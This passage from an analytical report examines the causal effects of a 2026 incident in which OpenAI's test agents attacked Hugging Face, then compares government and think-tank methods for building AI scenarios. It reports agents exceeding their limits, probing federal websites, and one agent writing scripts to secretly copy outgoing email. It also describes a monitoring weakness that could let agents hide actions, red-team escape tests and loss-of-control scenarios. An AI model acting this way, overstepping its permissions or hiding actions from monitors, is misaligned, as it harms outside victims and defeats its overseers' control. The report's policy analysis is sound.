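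Many of these disclosures resulted from the July attack. It led OpenAI to begin a broad review of its agents' activity, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A review like this finds old incidents as well as new ones, so a plot of incidents by month of disclosure would rise steeply after July even if the agents were behaving no worse than before. A causal map therefore needs to date each incident by when it happened and include a separate variable for how hard people are looking.

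### Telling a cause from a predecessor

A later event is an effect of an earlier one if, without the earlier one, it would not have happened, or would have happened later or differently. We cannot observe 2026 without the attack, so the evidence is indirect. It helps to know whether the later event was already under way before the attack, whether the people responsible for it cite the attack, and whether other causes would have been enough to produce it.

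How much the second event should raise a planner's confidence in a causal link depends heavily on how likely that event was anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner gives even odds to the claim that incidents like this lead companies to halt training. If the claim is true, a halt has a 90% chance of happening. If it is false, there is still a 30% chance of a halt for some other reason. Seeing a halt should then raise the planner's confidence in the claim from 50% to 75%. Now take the claim that incidents like this lead to federal investigations, also at even odds. Suppose an investigation has a 90% chance of happening if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Seeing one should then raise the planner's confidence only from 50% to 53%.

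### The training pauses

The best-supported causal link in this case is between the attack and OpenAI's first halt. On 20 July, the day after the alert, the company shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The timing is hard to explain otherwise. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead.

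The August pause had more than one cause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also lists early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for hacking in OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its internal research. Without the attack, OpenAI might still have paused because of the Astra evidence, perhaps later or for less time. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much each cause contributed to the two-week pause.

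When the agents' activity crashed an internal service on 4 July, staff treated it as a security fault and the tests were running again within days. Two weeks later, OpenAI stopped training when it understood that agents were acting together and had harmed another company. The agents' behaviour was similar on both occasions, although the damage had grown. The biggest changes were that OpenAI's leaders now understood the behaviour and that there was an outside victim. Both changes came at once, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

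OpenAI's public disclosure that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer can't have triggered its second training pause, because the pause had already begun. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision to pause came just hours after the disclosure on Friday 25 September, which made the disclosure look like the cause. But OpenAI later said that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start on 20 September, five days before the disclosure. OpenAI said it paused because a research model had gained limited internet access that month, though the company may already have known about the activity on government websites.

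Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

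Incidents continued after the restart, on a smaller scale. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* dates this to a few weeks before the disclosure, so it probably happened after training resumed. OpenAI had already said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again.

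### The federal investigation and the lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation may not have been a response to the attack, because *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that it had been running for weeks and predated OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) cites a report that it had been going for months, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says it began in the summer. All three accounts fit a start in June or July.

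This rules out OpenAI's disclosure as the trigger, but not quite the attack itself, because Hugging Face had published its own account on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's, and an agency could have reacted to that. Still, the FTC had other reasons to look at these companies. It questioned OpenAI about its security practices in 2023, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

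The attack probably did change the investigation. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, cites a source who said the FTC had taken early steps before OpenAI's disclosure. It describes the inquiry as speeding up as companies failed to control their systems. On 14 October the agency formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents as well as privacy policies. Without the summer's incidents, the FTC would probably still have investigated, but more slowly, and with more attention to privacy and less to runaway agents.

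The lawsuits are easier to trace, because a complaint has to state its grounds. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and California sued on 16 November. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, a Czech news report, the state's complaint describes about 700 agents and some 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite knowing its safeguards were inadequate, and that the company's own inquiry had found at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI disputes the allegations and objects that the state has singled it out for a risk the whole industry faces. California could not have filed this complaint without the attack, though it might have sued OpenAI over something else.

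Other state cases are less directly connected to the attack. When Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on 28 September, he cited the news that the companies were examining tens of thousands of possible incidents. His request is therefore linked to the July attack only through the reviews that followed it. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI in mid-October under consumer protection laws. Engadget groups their suit with other AI safety cases, which shows that it is part of the same wave of cases but not that the attack led to it.

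### The White House accord

On 29 September President Donald Trump brought AI executives to the White House, including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their companies signed a voluntary pledge to run safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and the making of chemical weapons. The attack may have led to this pledge. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Amodei used the July events in a September essay to argue that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for slower development about two weeks before the pledge.

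But companies have signed such pledges without an attack to prompt them. In July 2023, seven AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. A president who opposes new AI laws also has a reason to prefer a pledge, since it lets him show concern without regulating. Some accord might well have come in 2026 or 2027 without the attack, which probably affected the timing and the emphasis on hacking.

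The accord's content matters more to the causal map than its origin. Walker notes that its rules are close to what the companies were already doing. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", arguing that critics wanted to stop American progress while the country led China. An event can therefore cause a new policy without changing the level of restriction much.

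### The US–China dialogue

On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Export controls on chips were not up for negotiation (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to the alert channel later that week. The White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

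There is little direct evidence that the Hugging Face attack led to the proposal for an AI accident alert system, although the timing, two months after the attack, suggests a link. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying the dialogue aimed to exchange methods of testing models before release and to keep human judgement in command. He does not mention Hugging Face in those remarks. The two governments also had other reasons to meet. China's commerce ministry described the September conversation as a first AI dialogue within the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House summary of the summit listed the AI channel beside tolls on international waterways and Iran's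 nuclear programme. AI would probably still have come up without the attack, but a channel for incidents seems less likely.

If Trump and Xi's discussion of AI in November counts as the promised session, then it took place, but late in the month it was unclear whether officials had held a separate one. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the session as due and noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that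 no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

A series of technology outages in November may instead explain Trump's turn towards guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he was under pressure over the outages at the time and had replaced the White House cyber director, but it does not claim that the outages led to the guardrails. They hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and the homeland security secretary said on television that a contact believed AI could be behind them. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and IBTimes UK found no evidence of a malicious AI. The rumour could still have influenced policy, because voters and presidents respond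 to what they believe has happened.

### Loops and delays in the light of the case

| Response | Date | Days after the attack began | What it restricted by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down a training service | 20 July | 9 | Training that used the service, some of which later resumed |
| OpenAI announces its first pause | 18 August | 38 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run for longer |
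| US proposes an alert system to China | 20 September | 71 | Nothing |
| White House accord | 29 September | 80 | Little that companies were not already doing |
| FTC demands documents | 14 October | 95 | Nothing directly |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 128 | Nothing until a court rules |

The case supports the link from incidents to restrictions, but mostly for restrictions that companies place on themselves. OpenAI acted within a day of its own alert. Governments' first steps came after two to four months and restricted very little. The relevant delay in the toy model lasts until a rule slows deployment, and by late November no court or agency had imposed such a rule in this case. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still calling for a pause in advanced AI development, which she said could not wait until 2027.

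The ten-variable map also misplaces some arrows. It shows incidents resulting from deployment, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. A better map would include an arrow directly from capability to incidents. The attack fits CFG's expectation that an arms race would move accidents into the laboratory, although this one spread beyond the laboratory to another company.

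Restriction also acted at a different point from the one on the map, where it works through deployment. OpenAI stopped training, which slows capability directly, and kept its products on sale. No safety decision kept a new product from customers until late September, when OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. There was therefore little reason for the attack to reduce revenue in the short run. Customers who lost trust would tend to leave when their contracts came up for renewal, and investors value companies on years of expected earnings. Even if sales, valuations or data-centre budgets rose over these months, that would not show the attack was harmless, since they might have risen faster without it.

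Rivalry with China seems to have weakened restriction as well. Trump has argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China, and he cited the American lead when he refused to slow down. This suggests the map is missing a negative arrow from rival strength to restriction. The evidence for that arrow is only the reason a politician gave, and Trump also opposes rules that would "control or stifle" AI on other grounds.

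A recent poll reported by CBS News found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, and that eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These figures can't be attributed to the attack without a comparable poll from before July. Voters in the November midterm elections also turned against the unlimited growth of data centres, which had drawn complaints about noise and pollution. That would mean investment can provoke opposition directly, without an incident or job losses.

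The case offers very little evidence about the loop through job losses, and it does not show that competition made OpenAI careless. The company ran the test with reduced safeguards to learn what its models could do, and a developer with no rivals might have done the same. It restarted the tests within days of the July crash, which could reflect haste or a belief among staff that they had fixed the problem. OpenAI's two pauses are also not examples of the toy model's swings. By the company's account, each pause ended when repairs were far enough along, whereas the swings in the model come from a regulator reacting to old figures.

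### How far one case can support a model

A single case can show that a causal link is possible and roughly how long the effect takes, but not how often the link operates. Analysts study the Hugging Face attack because it had large consequences, and incidents that lead to nothing rarely get a technical report. If OpenAI's team had dealt with the messages it saw in late May, there might have been no attack or lawsuits, and analysts might never have studied the incident. A model built only from famous cases will therefore overstate the link from incidents to restriction.

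This attack was also unusual in ways that probably sped up the response. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and published within days, when many companies would have kept quiet. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, which made it easier for the two companies to explain the events together. The harm was also small. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has warned that a similar loss of control could happen in financial markets, where losses might spread to people who had never heard of the developer. A government might then use emergency powers within hours, so the delays in the table would not be a reliable basis for predicting its response.

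Researchers could learn more by comparing incidents that differ in one main respect. For example, two companies might each discover that their agents had entered outside systems, but the press might report only one of the cases. If both companies paused training, publicity would matter less than the July events suggest. The reviews under way at OpenAI and Anthropic could supply such cases if the companies publish the minor incidents too, with the dates they found them and what they did next.

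## How a set of AI scenarios is built

A causal model allows far more futures than anyone can plan for. Even if each variable in the ten-variable map could only be high or low, there would be 1,024 combinations. Scenario builders have to reduce a set that large to four or five stories that a minister will read, so much of their work is deciding what to leave out.

### The two-axis grid

In the usual shortcut, workshop participants pick the two critical uncertainties (drivers that matter greatly and whose outcomes are highly uncertain) that seem most important. They give each one two possible outcomes, which makes a grid of four cells, and write a scenario for each cell.

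*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) illustrates the grid with a simplified version of the choice that faced Shell's planners in 1972. The two drivers are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether the region stays at peace. If war breaks out, a united cartel can embargo a country that supplies its enemy. If the cartel splits and there is no war, economic growth continues. The paper does not explore the cell with a united cartel and a peaceful region, because that was the conventional expectation at the time and planners would learn little from it.

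The World Economic Forum built a similar grid for jobs in 2030, summarised in *ИИ заступает на смену*, an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant. One axis is whether AI capabilities grow exponentially or gradually. The other is whether workers and companies are well or poorly prepared to adapt. With gradual progress and well-prepared workers, AI mostly speeds up routine tasks. With exponential progress and poorly prepared workers, whole occupations disappear and most people can't get into the new ones. Worker displacement is limited in only one of the four cells.

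The grid is quick to build and easy to remember, but its writers still have to decide everything the two axes leave open. In the Forum's cell with exponential progress and well-prepared workers, regulation and social protection fall behind. Neither is on an axis, so a planner can't see how that future would look with better social protection. The axes may also affect each other. Faster AI progress leaves schools and employers less time to retrain people, so this cell is probably harder to reach than the other three, although the grid doesn't show that.

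### Morphological analysis step by step

Morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the mid-twentieth century, can handle more than two drivers. The builder lists the critical uncertainties and the possible outcomes of each, writes out every combination, and removes the inconsistent ones. Finally, the builder picks a few of the remaining combinations and writes a story for each.

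For example, a builder might start with three yes/no questions about 2030: whether AI can do most office work, whether firms let it work unsupervised, and whether office employment has fallen by a fifth. The answers can combine in eight ways. If the builder judges that employment could not fall that far unless firms let AI work unsupervised, that rules out two combinations. If the builder also judges that it could not fall that far unless AI can do most office work, that rules out one more. In one of the remaining five, AI can do most office work but firms insist on supervising it, and office employment has not fallen by a fifth. Someone who started with a story about job losses might never have thought of that scenario.

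Builders can find most contradictions by checking pairs of outcomes instead of every full combination. Nine yes/no uncertainties produce 512 combinations but only 144 pairs to judge, and each pair appears in a quarter of the combinations, so ruling it out removes all of them. Six uncertainties on a five-point scale produce 15,625 combinations and 375 pairs. Some contradictions appear only when three outcomes are combined, so careful builders check some triplets too.

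In practice, builders also remove combinations that are possible but unlikely or uninteresting. These are judgements about probability and usefulness rather than consistency, and two competent teams could easily disagree on them.

### Case one: the British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office, which advises ministers on science, has built two sets of scenarios. For the first, in 2023, it consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how governments deal with one another over it. It gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. It then tested every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13.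 Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

The analysis therefore removed 19 combinations, but voters still had 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from the remaining 13.

For the second set, published on 15 June 2026, the office kept the uncertainties broadly as they were. It separated labour displacement from adoption because the old heading had mixed up how widely people use AI with its effect on their jobs. It also replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 to 5. The team rewrote its earlier scenarios, merged two of them and added a new one, instead of sorting through the 15,625 possible combinations of scores.

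| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores run from the lowest to the highest outcome that the office thought plausible for 2030, so a score of 1 does not mean zero. In Slow Burn, capability is 1, but AI still writes nearly all software code. Progress slowed after 2028 because computing power and specialised data were scarce, and people remain better at open-ended work and strategic judgement. Distribution is 3, as the United States keeps a narrow lead and models that anyone can download have closed some of the gap with private ones. Security is 4 because defenders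 generally keep pace with hackers, although agents still surprise their operators by deleting emails. Adoption is 1 because worries about reliability and legal liability stop firms from giving AI much autonomy, and AI spreads at roughly the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century. Labour displacement is 1, with job losses mainly among the most junior staff, and cooperation is 3.

An annex to the same document gives Slow Burn's access score as 2. The slip is minor, and because the scores are judgements, a difference of one point doesn't mean much.

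The set's biggest strength is that it separates AI's capability from its consequences. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, and in both AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, firms use AI mainly to produce more, people keep reviewing its work, and Britain booms while unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms use it to replace staff, two American companies hold nearly all the market, and profits flow abroad. Unemployment reaches recession levels and growth falls. A treasury would therefore need to know more than how capable AI will be in 2030 to decide which outcome to budget for.

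Augmented Growth also shows that a combination can go against a general tendency without being inconsistent. The office believes that safety measures usually lag behind capability, yet this scenario combines a capability of 3 with the highest security score. In the scenario, this happens because dangerous incidents pushed developers to improve their safety work and allied governments to adopt shared standards. The Hugging Face attack fits the part about developers better than the part about governments, because OpenAI improved its controls while governments restricted very little.

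### Case two: the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) cut its 25 parameters to nine core ones and treated each as a yes/no question, such as whether agents can reliably do routine office tasks. This gave 512 combinations, and CFG published four rules for removing some of them.

| Combination removed | How many of the 512 contain it | CFG's reason |
|---|---|---|
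| No automated AI research, and no method for keeping very capable AI to its developer's goals | 128 | Without automated research, badly aligned AI is a smaller worry |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China, and no international agreement | 64 | The first two cannot both be true without an agreement |
| Powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download), and inadequate guardrails against misuse | 128 | The set should concentrate on cases where people misuse such models |
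| A US–China arms race, and no automated AI research | 128 | Governments would not race without the gains from automated research |

Many combinations break more than one rule, so adding up the numbers would count some combinations more than once. The nine parameters fall into four groups that no rule connects, so the survivors in each group can be counted separately and multiplied. No rule involves useful agents, so both answers survive. One rule links open-weight models and guardrails, which leaves 3 of their 4 combinations. The front-runner, the narrow lead and the agreement keep 7 of 8. Automated research, alignment and the arms race keep 5 of 8: if automated research arrives, the other two can go either way, which makes 4 combinations, and if it doesn't, only 1 survives. The total is 2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210.

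CFG therefore still had 210 combinations after applying its rules. It reduced these to about ten by grouping similar ones and asking which groups were "must-have" scenarios, so the selection rested mostly on judgement, as it did in Britain. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry then commented on drafts.

The rules also allow some odd combinations. In 84 of the 210, automated AI research arrives but agents cannot reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps. In 48, the American and Chinese governments are racing for a decisive advantage while a binding agreement between them restricts AI development. Both are possible, since research code may be easier to automate than office work, and a race could come before a treaty. But a single yes or no for each parameter can't show the order of events.

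Two of the rules do not match CFG's description of them. CFG says it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, because cases of misuse are more useful to policymakers. The printed rule does roughly the opposite by removing the combination of open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, where large-scale misuse is most likely, and keeping the combination with effective guardrails. Removing the second combination instead would still leave 210 combinations, but not the same ones.

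CFG's front-runner rule is confusing because CFG describes a narrow lead in two conflicting ways. The rule excludes scenarios that combine a narrow lead with a clear front-runner. CFG's list defines a narrow lead as the top American developer being less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one, and a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. An American front-runner can't have a narrow lead under these definitions, so the rule makes sense. But CFG's explanation describes a narrow lead as a lead of at least a year, which an American front-runner would always have, so the two conditions would not contradict each other. The rule also excludes one future that the list's definitions allow, in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everybody. The top American developer would then be behind, which meets the definition of a narrow lead because it is less than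 a year ahead.

These errors probably did little harm, because CFG did not follow the rules mechanically. Its finished set includes a scenario in which criminals misuse an open-weight model on a large scale. CFG calls its account a transparent record rather than a method for others to replicate. Readers can find errors like these only because CFG published its rules.

### What the CFG scenarios contain

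The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits, and in Big AI, a few companies dominate. The others are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The report also sorts the scenarios on a grid, by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or several control it. The grid has only four cells, so at least two scenarios share one, and it works as an index rather than as a way of building the set.

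In Plateau, for example, the result of one training run separates the two endings, so a reader knows what to watch. By 2026, high-quality training data is running short and investors are losing patience. In 2027 the leading company, which CFG calls FrontierAI, gambles on a run that uses five times as much computing power as any public model. In one ending, the run yields only modest gains, AI shares crash, and society gets time to adapt to cheap and useful tools. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good. By December 2027 researchers have removed its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

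The experts' comments also changed the set. CFG had first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts described a long, tense standoff instead, so CFG wrote both endings. It put rough numbers on the scenarios. In Plateau, the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth slows over time in every scenario. CFG advises readers to compare the scenarios' trends and not to rely on any single figure.

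### Sets that vary capability alone

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published four paths that AI could take to 2030, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses them. The paths differ only in how capable AI becomes, so readers can grasp them quickly, scientists can say what evidence would favour one over another, and the people building the scenarios don't need to guess how voters or firms will react.

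Economists can also calculate the consequences of each path. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, compares modest, substantial and extreme change in the United States by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

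But readers can easily mistake scenarios arranged from small to large effects for low, central and high forecasts, and assume the middle one is the most likely. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults, the median answers were consistent with the middle scenario. Unemployment also rises with growth from the modest scenario to the extreme one, whereas the British set includes a future with high unemployment and weak growth, which a finance ministry would find much harder to pay for.

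*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, starts from a similar scale. It draws on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government in March 2025. Its five capability paths run from a stall, with AI in 2030 barely better than today's, to superintelligence that vastly exceeds human abilities. It combines these paths with whether people can reliably control AI systems and whether there are many leading developers, a few or one, which gives 30 combinations.

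Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five of the 30. In AI Stall, progress stops and controllable systems spread widely. In Precarious Precipice, AI is still below human level but is advancing fast and could leap further at any time. Hypercompetition has two or more controllable superintelligences, Hyperpower has one, and in Rogue Superintelligence nobody is in control. They deliberately favoured extremes because they think governments neglect them. They left out human-level AI because developers could run many fast copies of it, so they expect it to turn into superintelligence almost immediately.

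Half of the 30 combinations have uncontrollable AI, but only one of the five chosen scenarios does, and that one involves superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota reasoned that less capable systems would be easier to control. In 2026, however, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents well short of superintelligence, which weakens the case for leaving out uncontrollable but less capable AI. Precarious Precipice mentions catastrophic accidents and the risk of losing control, but as side effects in a world of mostly controllable systems. The British office's scenarios covered this kind of failure better. In Open Frontier, published four weeks before the attack, capability is at its lowest score, and operators still occasionally lose control of AI systems, which cause service outages.

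*Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), published in November by the Wharton School, offers business leaders four trajectories to plan around. Snyder begins with the previous six months of news, including the Hugging Face attack, and thinks this news often points in very different directions. CFG's scenarios could not draw on any of it because CFG stopped taking in new events in April 2025.

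### Hard cases

**High capability with low adoption.** In the British set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would bring wider use. It accepts that adoption could lag behind capability if developers restrict access, or if law, culture or slow organisations get in the way, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. CIGI's set doesn't cover this case either, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota left adoption out of their three main variables and assumed that reliable systems would spread.

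The gap matters because such a future could be dangerous and hard to detect. If developers had systems far better than human experts but kept them inside the laboratory, for fear of accidents or because a government told them to, employment and productivity figures would look normal. Ministers who judged AI by its economic effects would conclude that little was happening, while the main risks built up in a few laboratories. A mild version of this already exists, since OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

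The two sets also disagree about what happens when AI progress slows. In Britain's Slow Burn scenario, firms hold back and the economy barely gains. In CIGI's scenario, progress stalls but competition makes AI cheap and reliable, so adoption surges, and many jobs disappear while others appear. Both scenarios are coherent, so a planner who had read only one might think that knowing AI research had slowed was enough to predict what would happen to jobs.

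The British scores describe a single date, but the office warns that the future could move from one scenario to another. Its notes on the years up to 2040 suggest, for example, that a breakthrough after a slow decade could catch institutions unprepared, and that full automation of AI research could turn Transformation Economy into something like Take-Off. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat a plateau and continued fast progress as nearly the same scenario, because people living through a plateau could not be sure it would last.

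CFG handles shifts between scenarios best, because it wrote its scenarios year by year and some of them share their early years until one event separates them. A plan can do well in each of two scenarios and still fail when the world shifts from one to the other. For example, a regulator might sensibly cut its AI staff during a slowdown, then need 200 specialists within six months of a breakthrough. A set meant for testing plans should therefore include at least one scenario in which the direction changes halfway through.

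The British office deliberately left out British government action so that departments can add a policy to a scenario and see what it changes. This is a sound way to test policies, but it makes the scenarios less believable as they stand. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, large protests break out and populist parties campaign against AI, while ministers do nothing. The omission matters little for AI capability, which depends mostly on American and Chinese companies, but much more for adoption and jobs, which British law on liability, hiring and benefits could change. The office says public trust could prove one of the most important factors if it led to major government intervention, which the scenarios exclude.

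CFG made a binding international agreement one of its core parameters, so its scenarios include government policy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota likewise note that a plateau could result from a coordinated ban on the most advanced systems as well as from technical limits. They think such a plateau would be hard to maintain but much less precarious. When a scenario includes policy, a government may take its own success for granted. A department can avoid this by including other countries' policies in the scenarios but not its own, then adding one version in which it responds as it probably would.

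In 2023 the British set had two overlapping scenarios about advanced AI that does not do what its operators intend. In 2026 the office merged them into Take-Off, which made room for Augmented Growth and gave a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. But one of the merged scenarios had a safety score of 4, and Take-Off has a 1, so the new set has no scenario that combines the highest capability with reasonable security. If a plan fails in Take-Off, a department can't tell whether it failed because the AI was very capable or because nobody controlled the AI. CIGI's set allows that comparison because people control the superintelligence in Hypercompetition and Hyperpower.

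### What makes a good set

Abdelwahed and colleagues collect the usual criteria for scenarios. Each scenario should be plausible, meaning it could happen even if it is unlikely. It should be internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what the organisation already expects. The set should be diverse, with scenarios that differ in structure rather than being variations on a single base case.

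These criteria can conflict. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, at least if it arrives soon, but two of their five scenarios assume that people do. They reasonably put relevance ahead of plausibility here, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for such control and need to see that control by one company or country would bring its own dangers, such as tyranny.

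Which scenarios are relevant depends on who is deciding. When the British health department adapted the government's scenarios, it assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that its strategic question was how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. This saved effort but removed the slow-progress scenarios, which would matter to a hospital trust about to sign a ten-year contract on the assumption that AI will keep improving. The three remaining scenarios score 4 or 5 for adoption in the original set. The department redefined adoption for its own purposes, and it would need to make sure its versions included a future in which capable AI exists but hospitals hardly use it.

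Diversity is the easiest of the criteria to measure. One simple way is to add up the differences between two scenarios' scores on each scale, which gives a total between 0 and 24 for the six British scales. Slow Burn and Take-Off are the furthest apart, at 17, and Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest, at 8. With invented scores of 5 for capability, 2 for security and 1 for everything else, the future in which very capable AI stays in the laboratory is closest to Take-Off, at 9. That is a bigger gap than the one between the closest existing pair, so on this measure it would deserve a place in the set.

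The measure depends on the choice of scales, however. When the British office gave labour displacement its own scale, separate from adoption, scenarios that differ over jobs moved further apart, even though their stories did not have to change. The measure also gives a one-point difference in security the same weight as a one-point difference in adoption, whereas a defence ministry would want more weight on security and an employment ministry more on adoption.

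In October 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues used a computer program to search for diverse scenarios. The analyst lists the actors, the possible events, the conditions for each event and the drivers that matter. The program then looks for chains of events up to a set length and returns one scenario for each different outcome on those drivers. The search doesn't favor familiar futures, and it produces the path to each end point, whereas morphological analysis gives only the end point.

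They tested the program on wars among six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events. Six countries make 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars. The program returned eight scenarios, which together included wars between five of the pairs. Three wars broke out among these countries by 1 January 2026, and all three appeared in the scenarios. If each war counts as one pair, five pairs picked at random would include all three about once in 45 attempts.

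That is better than picking at random, but an informed observer in 2021 would not have picked at random. Abdelwahed and colleagues also published the model after the wars, and knowing the outcome could have influenced which events they allowed. In a second test, on shipping routes, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the March 2021 blockage and the diversion of ships away from the Red Sea starting in December 2023, but not the production stops that followed in January 2024.

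Neither test concerned AI, where listing the possible events in advance would be harder. A war between two countries is a familiar kind of event, but an analyst in 2021 would have struggled to write down the conditions under which hundreds of AI agents, looking for the answers to a test, attack another company. The program can only combine events that somebody has already thought of, and morphological analysis has the same limit with uncertainties.

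## Whether AI scenarios should carry probabilities

The British government's five AI scenarios each come with scores on six scales but no probabilities, because the Government Office for Science put likelihood outside the scope of the work. Forecasters usually want probabilities, but scenario writers often refuse to give them.

### The argument against

Critics of probabilities make three claims: nobody can check the numbers, the scenarios overlap, and a number takes over the reader's judgement.

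A weather forecaster can check a 70% chance of rain by counting how many of a hundred days with that forecast were wet. Human-level AI can arrive only once and hasn't yet, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions of AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

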